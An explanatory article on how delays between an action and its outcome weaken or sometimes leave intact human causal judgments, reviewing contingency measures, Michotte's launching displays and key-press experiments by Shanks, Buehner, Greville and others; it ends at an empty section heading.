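# How a delay between an action and its outcome affects human judgments of cause

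## Causal judgment and how it is measured

When an outcome follows an action after a delay, people often judge the action to be a weak cause of it, or no cause at all, even when the statistical link between the two is strong. For example, someone might eat a new food at lunch and get a stomach ache late that evening. By then they have also had dinner and two cups of coffee, and the coffee is easier to blame than the lunch. Psychologists have studied this effect in experiments since the 1980s, and have also found conditions under which a delay barely weakens causal judgments or even strengthens them.

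Research on how people judge causes goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that nobody can see, hear or touch a causal relation. Greville (2011), in *Beyond Contiguity*, a doctoral thesis on timing and causal learning, gives the example of a wet cloth drying in the sun. An observer may see the cloth get drier, but not the water molecules taking up energy and leaving it. Hume proposed that people infer causes from three things they can observe: the cause comes before the effect, the two are close together in space and time, and the effect follows the cause repeatedly and reliably.

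Almost nobody disputes that time order is a cue to cause, although people may learn of events in a different order from the one in which they happened, as when a doctor sees a symptom before identifying the disease. Closeness in space matters a good deal when one object strikes another but much less in other cases. For example, a switch at one end of a room can light a lamp at the other. Most research on Hume's second cue therefore concerns time. Here, *contiguity* means closeness in time between cause and outcome, so a longer delay means less contiguity.

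Research on causal judgment has focused mostly on regularity. In *Time and Causality*, Buehner (2014) argued that models based on regularity alone poorly describe causal inference outside the laboratory. He also pointed out that timing and causal belief affect each other, because two events that people believe to be cause and effect seem closer together in time than two unrelated events separated by the same interval.

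### Contingency and causal power

The standard measure of regularity is *contingency*, written ΔP ("delta P"). It is the probability of the outcome with the cause minus its probability without the cause. The probability without the cause is called the *base rate*. Suppose the person with the stomach ache keeps a diary for 32 days and eats the new food on half of them.

| | Stomach ache | No stomach ache |
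|---|---|---|
| Ate the food | 12 (A) | 4 (B) |
| Did not eat it | 4 (C) | 12 (D) |

ΔP is A/(A+B) − C/(C+D), which here is 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.50. An ache is 50 percentage points more likely on a day with the food than on a day without it. If aches were equally likely on both kinds of day, ΔP would be zero, no matter how many times the food and an ache occurred together.

ΔP arguably understates the food's ability to cause aches, because on about a quarter of the days the person would have had an ache anyway, and on those days the food had no chance to show an effect. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed that people use observable quantities such as ΔP to infer a candidate cause's *causal power*, which they cannot observe. For a cause that produces an outcome, causal power is ΔP divided by one minus the base rate, which here is 0.50/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.67. In the table,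 other causes would account for aches on about 4 of the 16 days with the food. The food could make a difference on the other 12 days, and it did on 8 of them. This calculation assumes that the food acts independently of whatever else causes the aches.

The two measures can give different results for the same data. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, showed people the results of invented experiments on a protein that might turn a gene on, with 16 strands of DNA exposed to the protein and 16 not. In one version the share of strands with the gene on rose from 25% to 50%, and in another from 50% to 75%. ΔP is 0.25 in both, but causal power is 0.33 in the first and 0.50 in the second. Participants rated the two about equally, and rated a version with the diary's proportions (25% to 75%) higher than either. The similar ratings for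 the first two versions fit ΔP, but the averages include a second group, who judged whether a protein turned the gene off. For that group the two causal power values are swapped, so the comparison can't really show which measure fits people's judgments better.

Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) tested Cheng's theory in *From Covariation to Causation*. They write that most researchers accept causal power as the correct norm, but critics doubt that people's ratings follow it. Participants' answers were in line with causal power when a counterfactual question had them imagine the cause acting where the outcome would otherwise be absent. However, participants also had to answer with a frequency, and frequency questions by themselves tend to make people pay more attention to base rates, so either feature may have produced the result.

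Neither measure includes time. Both are calculated from counts, and before counting, someone must decide which ache goes with which lunch. The diary matches them by calendar day, so an ache that starts after midnight is recorded under the wrong date.

### Procedures and ratings

Experiments differ in whether the participant or the experimenter counts how often the outcome occurs with and without the action. In a *tabular* procedure, such as Shou and Smithson's, the experimenter gives participants the counts. This puts little strain on memory, but participants only read about the delay rather than experience it. If they still judge a cause to be weaker when its outcome is delayed, miscounting cannot be the reason.

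In a *trial-based* procedure, participants see one case at a time, such as a patient who did or did not receive a drug and then did or did not recover. The experimenter fixes where each case begins and ends, so participants who have to wait for an outcome still know which case it belongs to. However, Shou and Smithson note that people who see evidence case by case are less likely to remember all of it than people who read a summary.

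In a *free-operant* procedure, participants act whenever they like, and no cases are marked. They might tap a key for a few minutes and watch whether a lamp lights up. They have to work out for themselves which flash goes with which tap, and how often the lamp would have lit without any tapping. Of the three procedures, this is the closest to ordinary life. It is also the one where a delay can most disrupt judgments, because a late flash may arrive after the next tap or in a stretch with no taps. Its results are the hardest to interpret. If ratings fall as the delay grows, people may have lost track of which flash went with which tap, or they may have kept track but doubted that a cause would act so slowly.

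Whether results carry over from one procedure to another is partly unresolved. Edward Wasserman reported that people who read brief descriptions of events attribute causes much as people who experience the events do. *On Similarities between Causal Judgments in Experienced and Described Situations* (1991) reports more similarities, but questions whether the same mental process produces both kinds of judgment.

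At the end of most such experiments, the participant gives a *causal rating*, a number for how strongly the cause produces the outcome, often from 0 to 100. Some scales extend below zero so that people can report that an action prevents the outcome. The wording of the question varies between studies and can affect the ratings. Shou and Smithson asked 73 American adults three questions about the same evidence: how likely it was that the change in a gene was due to a protein, how strong the relationship between the two was, and how many strands out of 100 the protein would change in a new sample. Participants gave higher ratings for strength than for the prediction, with odds about 1.14 times as great, and were less sure of their predictions. Ratings of likelihood fell in between and did not differ reliably from either.

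In a follow-up with 100 people, causal ratings were higher when people reasoned backwards from a changed gene to its cause than when they reasoned forwards from the protein to its effect. When the backward question stated that the strands had been exposed to the protein before the gene changed, ratings rose and people agreed with one another more. Among 117 people whose question did not state this, those who thought it more likely that the sample had been exposed to the protein also gave higher causal ratings (correlation 0.48).

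These effects are modest compared with that of the evidence itself. Moving from either weaker version of the protein experiment to the strongest one multiplied the odds by roughly 1.4 to 1.5. Within a single experiment, where everyone answers the same question, wording alone cannot create a difference between short and long delays. But differences in wording do make raw numbers from separate experiments hard to compare. The wording also makes any low rating ambiguous, because the person may doubt that there is a link or be quite sure that there is a weak one.

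### General and singular judgment

A causal judgment can be *general*, about events of a type (whether the new food causes stomach aches), or *singular*, about one outcome (whether today's lunch caused tonight's ache). Some papers, such as *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019), call these type and token causation.

Knowing that one kind of event causes another does not settle whether it did so in a particular case. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013) gives the example of a marksman and a victim. Deciding whether his shot was the fatal one requires knowing what bullets do to bodies, but that knowledge is not enough. *Time and Singular Causation* (Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann, 2020) explains that another cause may have produced the effect first, which philosophers call preemption. In the paper's example, Mary took a medicine in the morning and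 now has a headache. Even if the medicine always causes headaches, this one might come from the unusual yoga exercise she did the same day, if that acted before the medicine could. In the standard philosophical example, two children who never miss, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at the same bottle at nearly the same speed, Suzy slightly earlier, and the bottle shatters. Most people would say that Suzy broke it, but a formula that uses only the strengths of the two causes gives a probability of 1 that Suzy's throw did it and also a probability of 1 that Billy's did.

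Timing is proper evidence in a singular judgment, because a person needs to know when each candidate event happened and how long each kind of cause takes to work. If a medicine normally acts within an hour, a headache that starts ten hours after a dose probably has another cause, even if the medicine does cause headaches in general.

Stephan and colleagues distinguish these judgments from *causal selection*, in which people call a dropped match the cause of a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Causal selection starts once a person accepts that the match and the oxygen each contributed.

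### Michotte's launching displays

In 1946, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published the first experimental evidence that timing affects impressions of cause. In his best-known display, a black square slides up to a red square and stops, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Observers report that the black square knocked the red one away, though they see only moving shapes. Michotte named this the *launching effect*. He then tested three observers, including himself, with a pause between the contact and the red square's departure. At 70 milliseconds they reported launching less often, and by 154 milliseconds they had stopped reporting it.

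White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, repeated the experiment with 50 students who knew nothing of the research, using pauses from 0 to 200 milliseconds. Average agreement that the black square had made the red one move by bumping into it fell from 8.54 with no pause to 5.16 at 100 milliseconds. It then changed little, and was 4.70, around the middle of the scale, at 200 milliseconds. Meanwhile, agreement that the red square had seemed to stick to the black one before moving off rose from 1.84 to 8.10. Few students at any pause thought that the red square had moved independently. The pause therefore weakened the impression of a push and changed its character but, contrary to Michotte's report, did not abolish it.

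White suspects that some of the students were reporting what they thought must have happened, not what they saw. An experiment he describes by Bechlivanidis and colleagues gives this some support. It used a display with a 250-millisecond pause. People who saw this display first rated it above 60 on a 101-point scale, but ratings were below the midpoint when people had already seen one ordinary launch. Estimates of the delay at which the causal impression disappears vary accordingly. Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, put it at half a second or less for adults.

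The launching effect differs in kind from the stomach-ache problem. A single viewing is enough to produce it, and Schlottmann and colleagues report that infants respond to it from about six months of age, when they can have little experience of collisions. Kominsky and Wenig (2025), in *Causal Perception(s)*, consider visual adaptation the strongest evidence that the effect belongs to vision. Watching many launches in one part of the visual field changes what people see there, and the change stays tied to the corresponding place on the retina. Such adaptation is typical of features like colour and motion, and conclusions that people reach by reasoning should not depend on where on the retina the evidence fell.

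In 1992, Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks showed people launching displays and asked how causal the event looked and whether the first event was necessary for the second. According to the summary by Jolley, Jones and Hemsley (1999) in *Causal processing and schizotypy*, only contiguity influenced how causal the event looked, while contingency had more influence on judgments of necessity. It seems that a person can see one object push another and still conclude, from repeated cases, that the second object would have moved without the push.

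Greville therefore separates causal perception, in which people see one thing act on another, from causal induction, in which they infer the link from what they have observed. Linking the stomach ache to the food is induction. So is judging how well a key press works, as in a 1989 experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson, where people judged the key press less effective the longer its result took to appear. The delays in that experiment ran to whole seconds, whereas fractions of a second determine whether a launch looks like a push.

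## Experiments in which people press a key and judge its effect

Most later work on delay starts from the experiment that Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson published in 1989. Buehner's doctoral thesis, *Delay and Knowledge Mediation in Human Causal Reasoning* (2002), describes it. Participants watched a triangle on a computer screen and pressed the space bar as often as they liked for a fixed time. Each press had a 75% chance of making the triangle flash, and the triangle never flashed without a press. The delay between a press and its flash ranged from 0 to 16 seconds. As the delay grew, people rated the space bar as less and less effective, until they rated it no higher than a bar that had no effect.

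Shanks and Pearson (1987), in *A Production System Model of Causality Judgement*, had reported a nearly identical experiment two years earlier, with average ratings for each delay. Sixteen students each worked through eight two-minute rounds. In four of the rounds, pressing a bar produced a flash 75% of the time, after a delay of 0, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. Each of these rounds was followed by a control round, in which the computer replayed the same flashes at the same times whatever the student did. After every round, the student rated how far pressing the bar had caused the flashes, from 0 (no effect) to 100 (always caused them).

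| Delay | Bar worked | Control (bar did nothing) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 69.8 | 21.4 | 48.4 |
| 4 seconds | 33.8 | 19.7 | 14.1 |
| 8 seconds | 34.7 | 26.8 | 7.9 |
| 16 seconds | 21.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |

Students rated a useless bar at about 20, not 0, so a rating of 34 is hard to interpret without its control. The control also needs to replay the same flashes, because ratings of a useless action depend on how often the outcome occurs. In another experiment in the same paper, with a scale from −100 to 100, people ended up rating a useless bar at about 1 when the triangle flashed in 87.5% of seconds, and at about −37 when it flashed in 12.5% of them. A control with fewer flashes would have received a different rating for reasons unrelated to delay.

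Accounts of the 1989 experiment differ on the delay at which people stopped telling the working bar from the control. Buehner writes that this happened at delays over 2 seconds. Msetfi, Wade and Murphy (2013), in *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, write that a 2-second delay lowered ratings and that delays of more than 4 seconds removed any impression of cause. Shanks and Dickinson are probably the best authority, since they were two of the experiment's three authors. In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity* (1991), they write that people could tell the difference at 0 and 2 seconds but not at 4 seconds or more. Buehner's account agrees with theirs if the experiment included no delay between 2 and 4 seconds.

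The exact cut-off matters little because it depends on how many students were tested. Shanks and Pearson counted the 14-point difference at 4 seconds as significant, but with 16 students it passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. In the table, the working bar loses more than two-thirds of its advantage between 0 and 4 seconds. The rest shrinks slowly, with no delay at which it suddenly disappears. The cut-off is the delay at which the remaining difference became too small to detect reliably in a group of that size, and a larger group might have shown a difference at longer delays.

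### Replications

Wasserman and Neunaber had already tested the effect of timing in 1986, though Shanks and Pearson point out that nobody before them had measured ratings over a graded series of delays. *Stimulus control and delayed outcomes in a human causality judgement task* (Reed, 2023) cites the 1986 work among studies in which people gave an action higher ratings because its outcome came quickly, even though the contingency was poor. Timing can apparently raise ratings of a weak cause as well as lower ratings of a strong one.

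In 1991 Shanks and Dickinson repeated the delay experiment with 24 people, who each experienced delays of 0, 2 and 4 seconds, with a replayed control after each. Among the half who rated the bar, ratings of the working bar fell as the delay grew, while ratings of the useless bar in the controls did not change reliably. They still rated the working bar above its control at all three delays, whereas people in 1989 had failed to tell the two apart at 4 seconds.

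The other 12 people gave no ratings and played for points. They gained 3 points for each flash and lost 1 for each press, so a press gained 1.25 points on average whatever the delay, and the best policy was to press as fast as possible. With no delay, they pressed much more often than in the control round. At 2 and 4 seconds they pressed no more than when the bar did nothing, so they earned fewer points than they could have. Shanks and Dickinson note that a press gains points on average only if it raises the chance of a flash by more than a third. Someone who thought the bar worked, but less well than that, would have had no reason to press it. This may be why the ratings showed a link at 4 seconds but the pressing did not.

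The points game also helps answer an objection discussed in the 1989 paper. People are used to computers that respond at once, so they might take "cause" to mean "is followed immediately by" and give a low rating to a bar with a delayed effect, even though they know it works. The people who played for points never had to interpret the word, and the delay affected them at least as much. However, this answers only the objection about wording. Someone who expects every key to act at once may conclude that something else caused a late flash, and that belief would lower both ratings and pressing.

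*Does temporal contiguity moderate contingency learning in a speeded performance task* (Schmidt and De Houwer, 2012) describes an experiment by Elsner and Hommel (2004) that did not ask participants to judge cause. Participants pressed keys in response to arrows, and each key produced its own irrelevant tone after 0.05, 1 or 2 seconds. Later they pressed keys in response to the tones. If they had linked each key with its tone, they should have been faster when a tone called for the key that had earlier produced it. They were faster after delays of 0.05 and 1 second, but not after 2 seconds. So delay weakens the link between a press and its result even when people are not asked to judge cause.

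In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, Greville and Buehner (2012) ran a larger replication with 91 students. The delays were 0, 2 and 5 seconds, and a press lit the triangle either 75% or 50% of the time. The triangle also lit up by itself at a random moment in every 10 seconds, so participants could not assume that they had caused every flash.

Ratings fell sharply with delay. Delay accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings left after the other factors were set aside (a measure called partial eta squared), compared with about 31% for the difference between a 75% and a 50% success rate. Students distinguished the 75% button from the 50% button more clearly when there was no delay than when the delay was 2 or 5 seconds. In a second experiment, 66 students judged only the 75% button. Their ratings also fell with delay, which accounted for about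 27% of the variation by the same measure.

Greville and Buehner also tested whether the people whose ratings dropped most with delay were more impatient. The same students made imaginary choices between a smaller sum of money now and £200 or £10,000 after a wait of up to 20 years. Students were consistent within each task. For example, those whose ratings dropped most with delay for the 75% button also tended to show the largest drops for the 50% button (correlation 0.55). But the effect of delay on a student's causal ratings was almost uncorrelated with its effect on how they valued money (−0.11), and a second experiment again found no link. Greville and Buehner acknowledge that a missing correlation is weak evidence, but these results don't support the idea that people rate delayed causes low for the same reason that they prefer early rewards.

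### Signals that fill the gap

In experiments published in 1992 and 1999, Phil Reed again had people press the space bar and judge its effect on a triangle, but he put something on the screen during the delay, usually a row of Xs. The Xs appeared after a press that was going to produce a flash. According to Buehner's thesis, the Xs alone significantly raised people's ratings of delayed relations, although the instructions never mentioned them. Without the Xs, delay lowered ratings as it had in 1989.

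Reed (2023) repeated the finding with online volunteers, using a bar that produced a flash on half of presses. An empty 3-second delay before the flash lowered causal ratings compared with an immediate flash, though people still rated the bar above one that produced no flashes. Adding a signal during the delay raised the ratings.

Buehner doubts that experiments with a signal show people coping with a delay. If Xs appear as soon as a press has worked, the person learns immediately that the press did something, even though the flash is still seconds away, and the flash then adds little. Reed mentions the same possibility, and notes that in his 1999 experiments the benefit of the signal depended on how closely it followed the press, as one would expect if the signal works as early feedback.

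Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, found that a signal during the delay can leave ratings unchanged when the delay is short. In their game, 81 students pressed the space bar to fire at alien mushrooms, and explosions followed 2 or 6 seconds later. In half of the rounds, the sky turned grey for half a second, starting 1.5 seconds after each successful press. At a 2-second delay, the average rating was 65.6 without the signal and 65.3 with it. At 6 seconds, the signal raised it from 44.9 to 56.6.

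Many theories of learning would predict that the signal should lower ratings of the key press, because they hold that events before an outcome compete for credit, and the grey sky was closer to the explosion than the press was. With the 2-second delay, there was a little competition in how often people pressed, as the average fell from 36.7 to 33.0 presses per round when the signal was present, but the signal did not change the ratings. With the 6-second delay, people both pressed more and gave higher ratings when the signal was present. Alcalá and colleagues suggest that people treat the action and the signal as separate, competing causes when the outcome soon follows the action, and as a unit when the delay is longer.

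There may be a simpler explanation. With a 2-second delay, the signal came only half a second before the explosion, so it told people little that they weren't about to learn anyway. With a 6-second delay, it came 4.5 seconds before. The second experiment, which used only the 6-second delay, is consistent with this. The average rating was 31.0 with no signal, 36.7 with a signal at the end of the gap and 48.1 with one near the beginning. The instructions may also have helped, because players were told that a flash in the sky meant that their own weapon or a comrade's was firing. Reed's participants had no such hint about the Xs.

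The two experiments also show how much raw ratings vary between samples. The average rating for a 6-second delay with no signal was 44.9 in the first and 31.0 in the second, although the game was almost the same. This 14-point difference is as large as the effect of the working bar at 4 seconds in Shanks and Pearson's table.

### Fewer presses and masked presses

In a free-operant procedure, participants decide how much evidence to collect. Msetfi and colleagues warn that the sequence of events and the contingency that participants experience may therefore differ from those the experimenter programmed. Ratings can fall as the delay grows because people judge causes with delayed effects differently, or because they saw different evidence.

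People press less often when the outcome is delayed. Those who rated the bar in Shanks and Dickinson's experiment pressed it an average of 48.2 times a minute with no delay, 21.1 with a 2-second delay and 22.8 with a 4-second delay. Over a two-minute round with a 75% success rate, that works out at about 72 flashes with no delay and 32 with a 2-second delay. Greville and Buehner found the same pattern in both of their experiments, and suggest that people wait to see what each press does before pressing again. Waiting is sensible, but it leaves them with fewer cases to judge from.

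Having fewer cases can lower a rating by itself. In Shanks and Pearson's other experiment, people rated the bar repeatedly during a four-minute round. When pressing the bar raised the chance of a flash from 12.5% to 87.5%, their average rating was 41 after 10 seconds, 64 after one minute and 70 after two. Halving the evidence from two minutes to one lowered the rating by about 7 points, whereas a 4-second delay lowered it by 36 points in the experiment with the control rounds. The comparison is rough, because the scales differed and pressing half as often is not quite the same as watching for half as long. But it suggests that a shortage of presses explains only a small part of the drop.

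Pressing less often might help people judge the key's effect, because someone who presses once and then waits will see only one flash that could belong to that press. Most people did not wait long enough. When the delay was 4 seconds, Shanks and Dickinson's raters pressed about every 2.6 seconds, so they often pressed again before the flash arrived. On average, a flash came 2.3 seconds after the most recent press, although the press that caused it was 4 seconds back. A person who assumed the latest press caused each flash would often have been wrong, and would have found that the time between press and flash kept changing.

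The other fault is more serious where it occurs, because it changes the contingency itself. In some versions of the task, the computer could have only one outcome pending at a time, so a press during the delay had no effect. Suppose that someone presses once a second, each press outside the delay has a 75% chance of producing a flash, and the flash comes 4 seconds later. The three presses after each successful one have no effect. It takes 1.33 presses outside the delay, on average, to get a success, so the person makes about 4.33 presses for every flash. The success rate is therefore 23% instead of 75%, and low ratings would be accurate.

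A related problem affected an earlier study of ageing by Mutter and Williams (2004). The computer divided time into stretches of 1 or 4 seconds and decided at the end of each stretch whether the triangle would flash. Mutter, DeCaro and Plumlee (2009), in *The role of contingency and contiguity*, explain that people pressed many times in the longer stretches, and most of those presses had no effect. This probably lowered the proportion of presses that worked.

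Masking cannot explain the effect of delay in general, because ratings also fell with delay in three experiments without it. In Shanks and Pearson's task, presses during the delay could produce their own flashes. Greville and Buehner also gave every press its own chance of producing a flash. Shanks and Dickinson found that, for the people who gave ratings, presses had worked 75%, 75% and 72% of the time at delays of 0, 2 and 4 seconds.

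Another problem remains after masking is removed, because most of these experiments had the same people judge both immediate and delayed relations. Buehner and May found in 2003 that people rated a delayed relation markedly lower if they had already worked with an immediate one. Shanks and Dickinson's participants saw an immediate relation before they began, because the instructions asked them to press the bar a few times and the triangle lit up at once. Someone who has just seen the bar work instantly has some reason to think it has stopped working when nothing happens for 4 seconds.

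Reed's 2023 experiments show that the same delay can suggest a poor cause to people who compare it with an immediate outcome and a good cause to people who compare it with no outcome. For one group, the triangle flashed at once when a black circle was on the screen and after 3 seconds when a blue-green circle was there. For another group, the blue-green circle also went with a 3-second delay, but the triangle never flashed with the black circle. Reed then tested both groups with shades from green to blue and no flashes. The first group gave its lowest ratings to the blue-green shade it had trained with and higher ratings to shades further away from it. The second group gave its highest ratings to the trained shade.

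In one task of Greville and Buehner's second experiment, participants watched three cartoon hands press three buttons, instead of pressing a key themselves, and decided which button lit a triangle after a delay of 0, 2 or 5 seconds. Accuracy fell as the delay grew, so the effect does not depend on people gathering less evidence through their own presses. People whose ratings suffered less from delay in the key-press task also tended to choose the right button more often (correlation 0.36). However, each hand pressed once every 4 seconds, so with a 5-second delay all three hands had usually pressed again before the triangle lit. The task therefore measures how well people tell rival causes apart as much as how they judge a delayed one.

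The study by Mutter and colleagues controls for more of these problems than the others. It tested 48 young adults (average age about 20) and 48 older adults (about 70) on marked trials. Each trial began with a row of boxes counting down a short interval, during which the person could press the space bar once or not at all. The outcome followed after 1 second for half of the people and after 4 seconds for the other half. Nobody could press again during the delay, so there was nothing to mask, and each person judged only one delay. People pressed on about half of the trials in every condition.

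Both age groups still gave the bar a lower rating with a 4-second delay than with a 1-second delay when pressing raised the chance of a flash from 12.5% to 87.5%. Delay accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings. That is much less than in Greville and Buehner's experiments, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Mutter and colleagues compared different people with one another and had no condition without a delay.

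Young and older adults differed in their judgments when pressing the bar prevented flashes, lowering the chance of a flash from 87.5% to 12.5%. Young adults recognised this better with the 1-second delay than with the 4-second one. Older adults judged it poorly at both delays, and did no better in a further test with a delay of only 0.05 seconds. Mutter and colleagues suggest that learning about prevention requires people to think of an event that did not happen, and that this becomes harder with age. When pressing the bar produced flashes, which would not require this, age made no reliable difference to the ratings or to how much the delay lowered them.

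Participants in this experiment could hardly have lost track of which press went with which flash, because each trial had at most one of each. Their memory of the press may have faded during the 4-second wait, as theories based on association would predict. Or they may have remembered the press but doubted that a computer key would take 4 seconds to do anything. Most key-press experiments cannot separate these explanations, because they use a device that people already expect to respond at once and don't tell participants how long to wait. The delay is also usually the same after every press, which makes the delay easier to learn. Greville and Buehner's *Temporal predictability facilitates causal learning* (2010) reports that people consistently rate a relation as weaker when the delay varies.

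## Experiments that change how long people expect the effect to take

People may give delayed causes low ratings because they expect the effect to come sooner. Experimenters can test this by keeping the delay the same and changing how long people expect it to be.

In 1986, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed that knowing how a cause works lets people connect it to a delayed effect. Buehner, who tested the proposal in his thesis, calls it the *knowledge-mediation hypothesis*. Einhorn and Hogarth agreed with Hume that closeness in time helps people find causes, but they thought it does so mainly by drawing attention to events that go together. When events are far apart in time, people need some other reason to connect them. For example, it takes some knowledge of biology to connect a birth with intercourse many months earlier.

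Closeness in time can also count against a cause. Suppose a man starts smoking on Monday and learns on Tuesday that he has lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer, but not overnight, so most people would look for another cause, such as 20 years of work in a coal mine.

Buehner gives the example of a green light that comes on a minute after someone presses a button. A person who thinks the button is an ordinary switch will conclude that something else turned on the light. At a pedestrian crossing, though, a minute is about the delay people expect. If the light there turned green the instant someone pressed the button, they would doubt that the button had caused it, because the light was probably about to change anyway.

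If people judge cause partly by when they expect the effect, they should tolerate a delay they expect and doubt that an action caused an effect that came too early. In computer experiments, people have tolerated expected delays, though often only partly. These experiments have mostly not found that people doubt the cause when the effect comes too early.

### How a delay changes the count

In a free-operant procedure, the outcomes people credit to their action depend on how long they believe the cause should take to work, called the *expected timeframe*. In 1987, Shanks and Dickinson considered the possibility that people count an outcome that comes too late as one that happened on its own, a mistake known as *attribution shift*.

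For example, in a two-minute round divided into 60 two-second intervals, a person might press a key once in each of 20 intervals. If 15 of the presses produce an immediate outcome and nothing else produces one, the probability of an outcome is 0.75 in the intervals with a press and 0 in the other 40, so ΔP is 0.75.

Now suppose that the presses are random and each outcome comes 5 seconds after its press, but the person looks for it only within the two-second interval that contains the press. An outcome is then no more likely to land in an interval with a press than in any other. A third of the intervals contain a press, so about 5 of the 15 outcomes land in those and about 10 in the rest. The probability of an outcome is 5/20 with a press and 10/40 without one, which are both 0.25, so ΔP is 0.

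Regular pressing can even make the key seem to prevent the outcome. If someone presses exactly every 6 seconds, at the start of every third interval, each outcome occurs in an interval without a press.

| Timing of outcomes and presses | Outcomes in the 20 intervals with a press | Outcomes in the 40 intervals without | Apparent ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate outcomes | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5-second delay, random presses | about 5 | about 10 | about 0 |
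| 5-second delay, a press every 6 seconds | 0 | 15 | −0.375 |

The loss is so large because, as Greville explains, people record a late outcome twice, once as a cause without an effect and again as an effect without a cause. Someone who looked for outcomes up to 5 seconds after each press would recover the true figure of 0.75 from the same events. But a longer search will sometimes pick up an outcome that belongs to a different press, because with 20 presses in two minutes, the next press comes after about 6 seconds on average and often sooner.

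The masking described earlier makes some presses fail, but attribution shift does not. In this example, the key works on 75% of presses throughout, and only the person's count is wrong.

Shanks and Dickinson thought they had evidence against attribution shift. They had people alternate between two keys, each of which gave a 75% chance of a flash, compared with 25% without a press. One key worked at once and the other after 4 seconds. If people had thought the slow key's flashes came on their own, the base rate would have seemed higher and ratings of both keys should have fallen, but only the slow key's did.

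Buehner disagrees with Shanks and Dickinson's reading. People rated the fast key higher than identical keys in a control condition that had no slow key, and higher than its true contingency. He thinks people attributed some of the slow key's flashes to the fast key, an easy mistake for someone who keeps switching between the two. Shanks and Dickinson did not report when the presses and flashes occurred, so their experiment cannot show which reading is right.

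### Telling people about the delay

The simplest way to change the expected timeframe is to tell people there may be a delay. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, examined the effects of prior knowledge, earlier experience and how the computer handles presses. Buehner's thesis appears to describe the same experiments in detail.

He repeated the space-bar task with 50 people, who judged a bar that worked on 75% of presses, once with no delay and once with a 4-second delay. Before they began, he told some of them that the triangle would sometimes light up only after a delay, and had them produce five such late flashes. Delay lowered the ratings overall, but less among the people he had warned than among those he had not.

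This version of the task had the masking fault, which affected the unwarned people more because they pressed more often. In the delayed round, 41% of their presses worked, compared with about 62% for the warned people. The warned people may have given higher ratings simply because the bar worked better for them.

Buehner therefore ran the experiment again with 47 people, giving every press its own chance of producing a flash. The proportion of presses that produced one was now about the same at both delays. Delay still lowered ratings less in the warned group, so the warning itself seems to have helped.

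He also concluded that delay no longer made a significant difference to the warned group. The difference just missed significance, with a test statistic of 2.01 against a threshold of about 2.02. The group's ratings still averaged about 20 points lower with the delay, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 23 people in the group, this is evidence that the warning made the drop smaller, but weak evidence that it removed the drop.

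The first of these experiments also showed the order effect described earlier, in which people rate a delayed bar lower if they have already worked with an immediate one. The 13 people who had the warning and started with the delayed bar rated it 75 on average and the immediate bar 88. The difference was not significant. Buehner calculated that a group of that size had a 94% chance of revealing a true drop of 30 points, but the chance of detecting a 13-point drop, the size he observed, was much lower.

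The order made no reliable difference to ratings once every press could work. Buehner suggests that people were by then too accurate for order to have much effect. In related work with York Hagmayer, however, earlier experience did affect judgments. People who had previously seen delayed outcomes took a delayed sequence as a sign that the action produced the outcome, while people who had seen immediate outcomes thought the action prevented the outcome or had nothing to do with it. Attribution shift can explain a reversal like this, because someone who looks only for immediate outcomes may find more of them when the action is absent.

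### Light bulbs and grenades

Buehner's warning came with five late flashes, so people experienced the delay as well as knowing about it. To give people the knowledge without the experience, he used cover stories. He first asked people online how long various effects should take. In the final version, 38 people gave a median of 8 seconds for a fired grenade to explode miles away, and 0 seconds for a bulb to light after someone flicks a switch.

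He then built two versions of a task, one in which people clicked a button to switch on a light bulb and one in which they clicked it to fire a grenade into a distant training range. The button worked on 75% of clicks in both versions, and the instructions said that other people might also be switching on the light or firing grenades. The versions differed only in the story and the matching pictures and sounds.

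At first, the stories did not change the effect of delay. Eighteen students judged both the bulb story and the grenade story, at delays of 0, 2 and 5 seconds. Between the shortest and the longest delay, average ratings fell from 80 to 50 for the bulb and from 82 to 52 for the grenade. Buehner suspected that the students had noticed that the same program ran both stories.

He next gave each of 124 people a single story and a single delay. With a 5-second delay, the average rating was 48 for the grenade and 18 for the bulb. But the grenade also received higher ratings with no delay (73 against 56), and the experiment did not reliably show that the story changed the effect of the delay. Many people also gave ratings close to either 0 or 100 for the slow grenade. He blamed his question, which asked how many effects would follow 100 clicks if nobody else were acting. Some people may have taken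 this to mean that nobody else had been acting.

The last experiment used a plain scale from 0 to 100 and 160 visitors to his department.

| Story | No delay | 5-second delay | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 74.1 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| Grenade | 74.7 | 51.2 | 23.5 |

The drop in ratings was about a third smaller with the grenade story than with the bulb story. This difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, though the grenade's rating at 5 seconds was reliably higher than the bulb's. The grenade experiments match those that Buehner and May published in 2002, which Greville also describes as reducing the negative effect of delay without removing it.

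*Abolishing the effect of reinforcement delay on human causal learning* (Buehner and May, 2004) reports the clearest case in which a delay did not weaken judgments of cause. According to Greville, all participants judged how strongly a switch caused a light bulb to turn on. Some believed that it was an ordinary bulb, which should light at once, and others that it was an energy-saving bulb, which lights after a delay. Those who expected the energy-saving bulb rated the delayed switch as highly as the immediate one.

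Familiarity may explain why the bulb scenario removed the effect of delay while the grenade scenario only reduced it. Buehner points out that students use light switches many times a day but have probably never fired a grenade, so their beliefs about grenades are less firm. People were also told directly about the energy-saving bulb's timing, but had to work out for themselves how long a grenade should take.

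### Estimates of both probabilities

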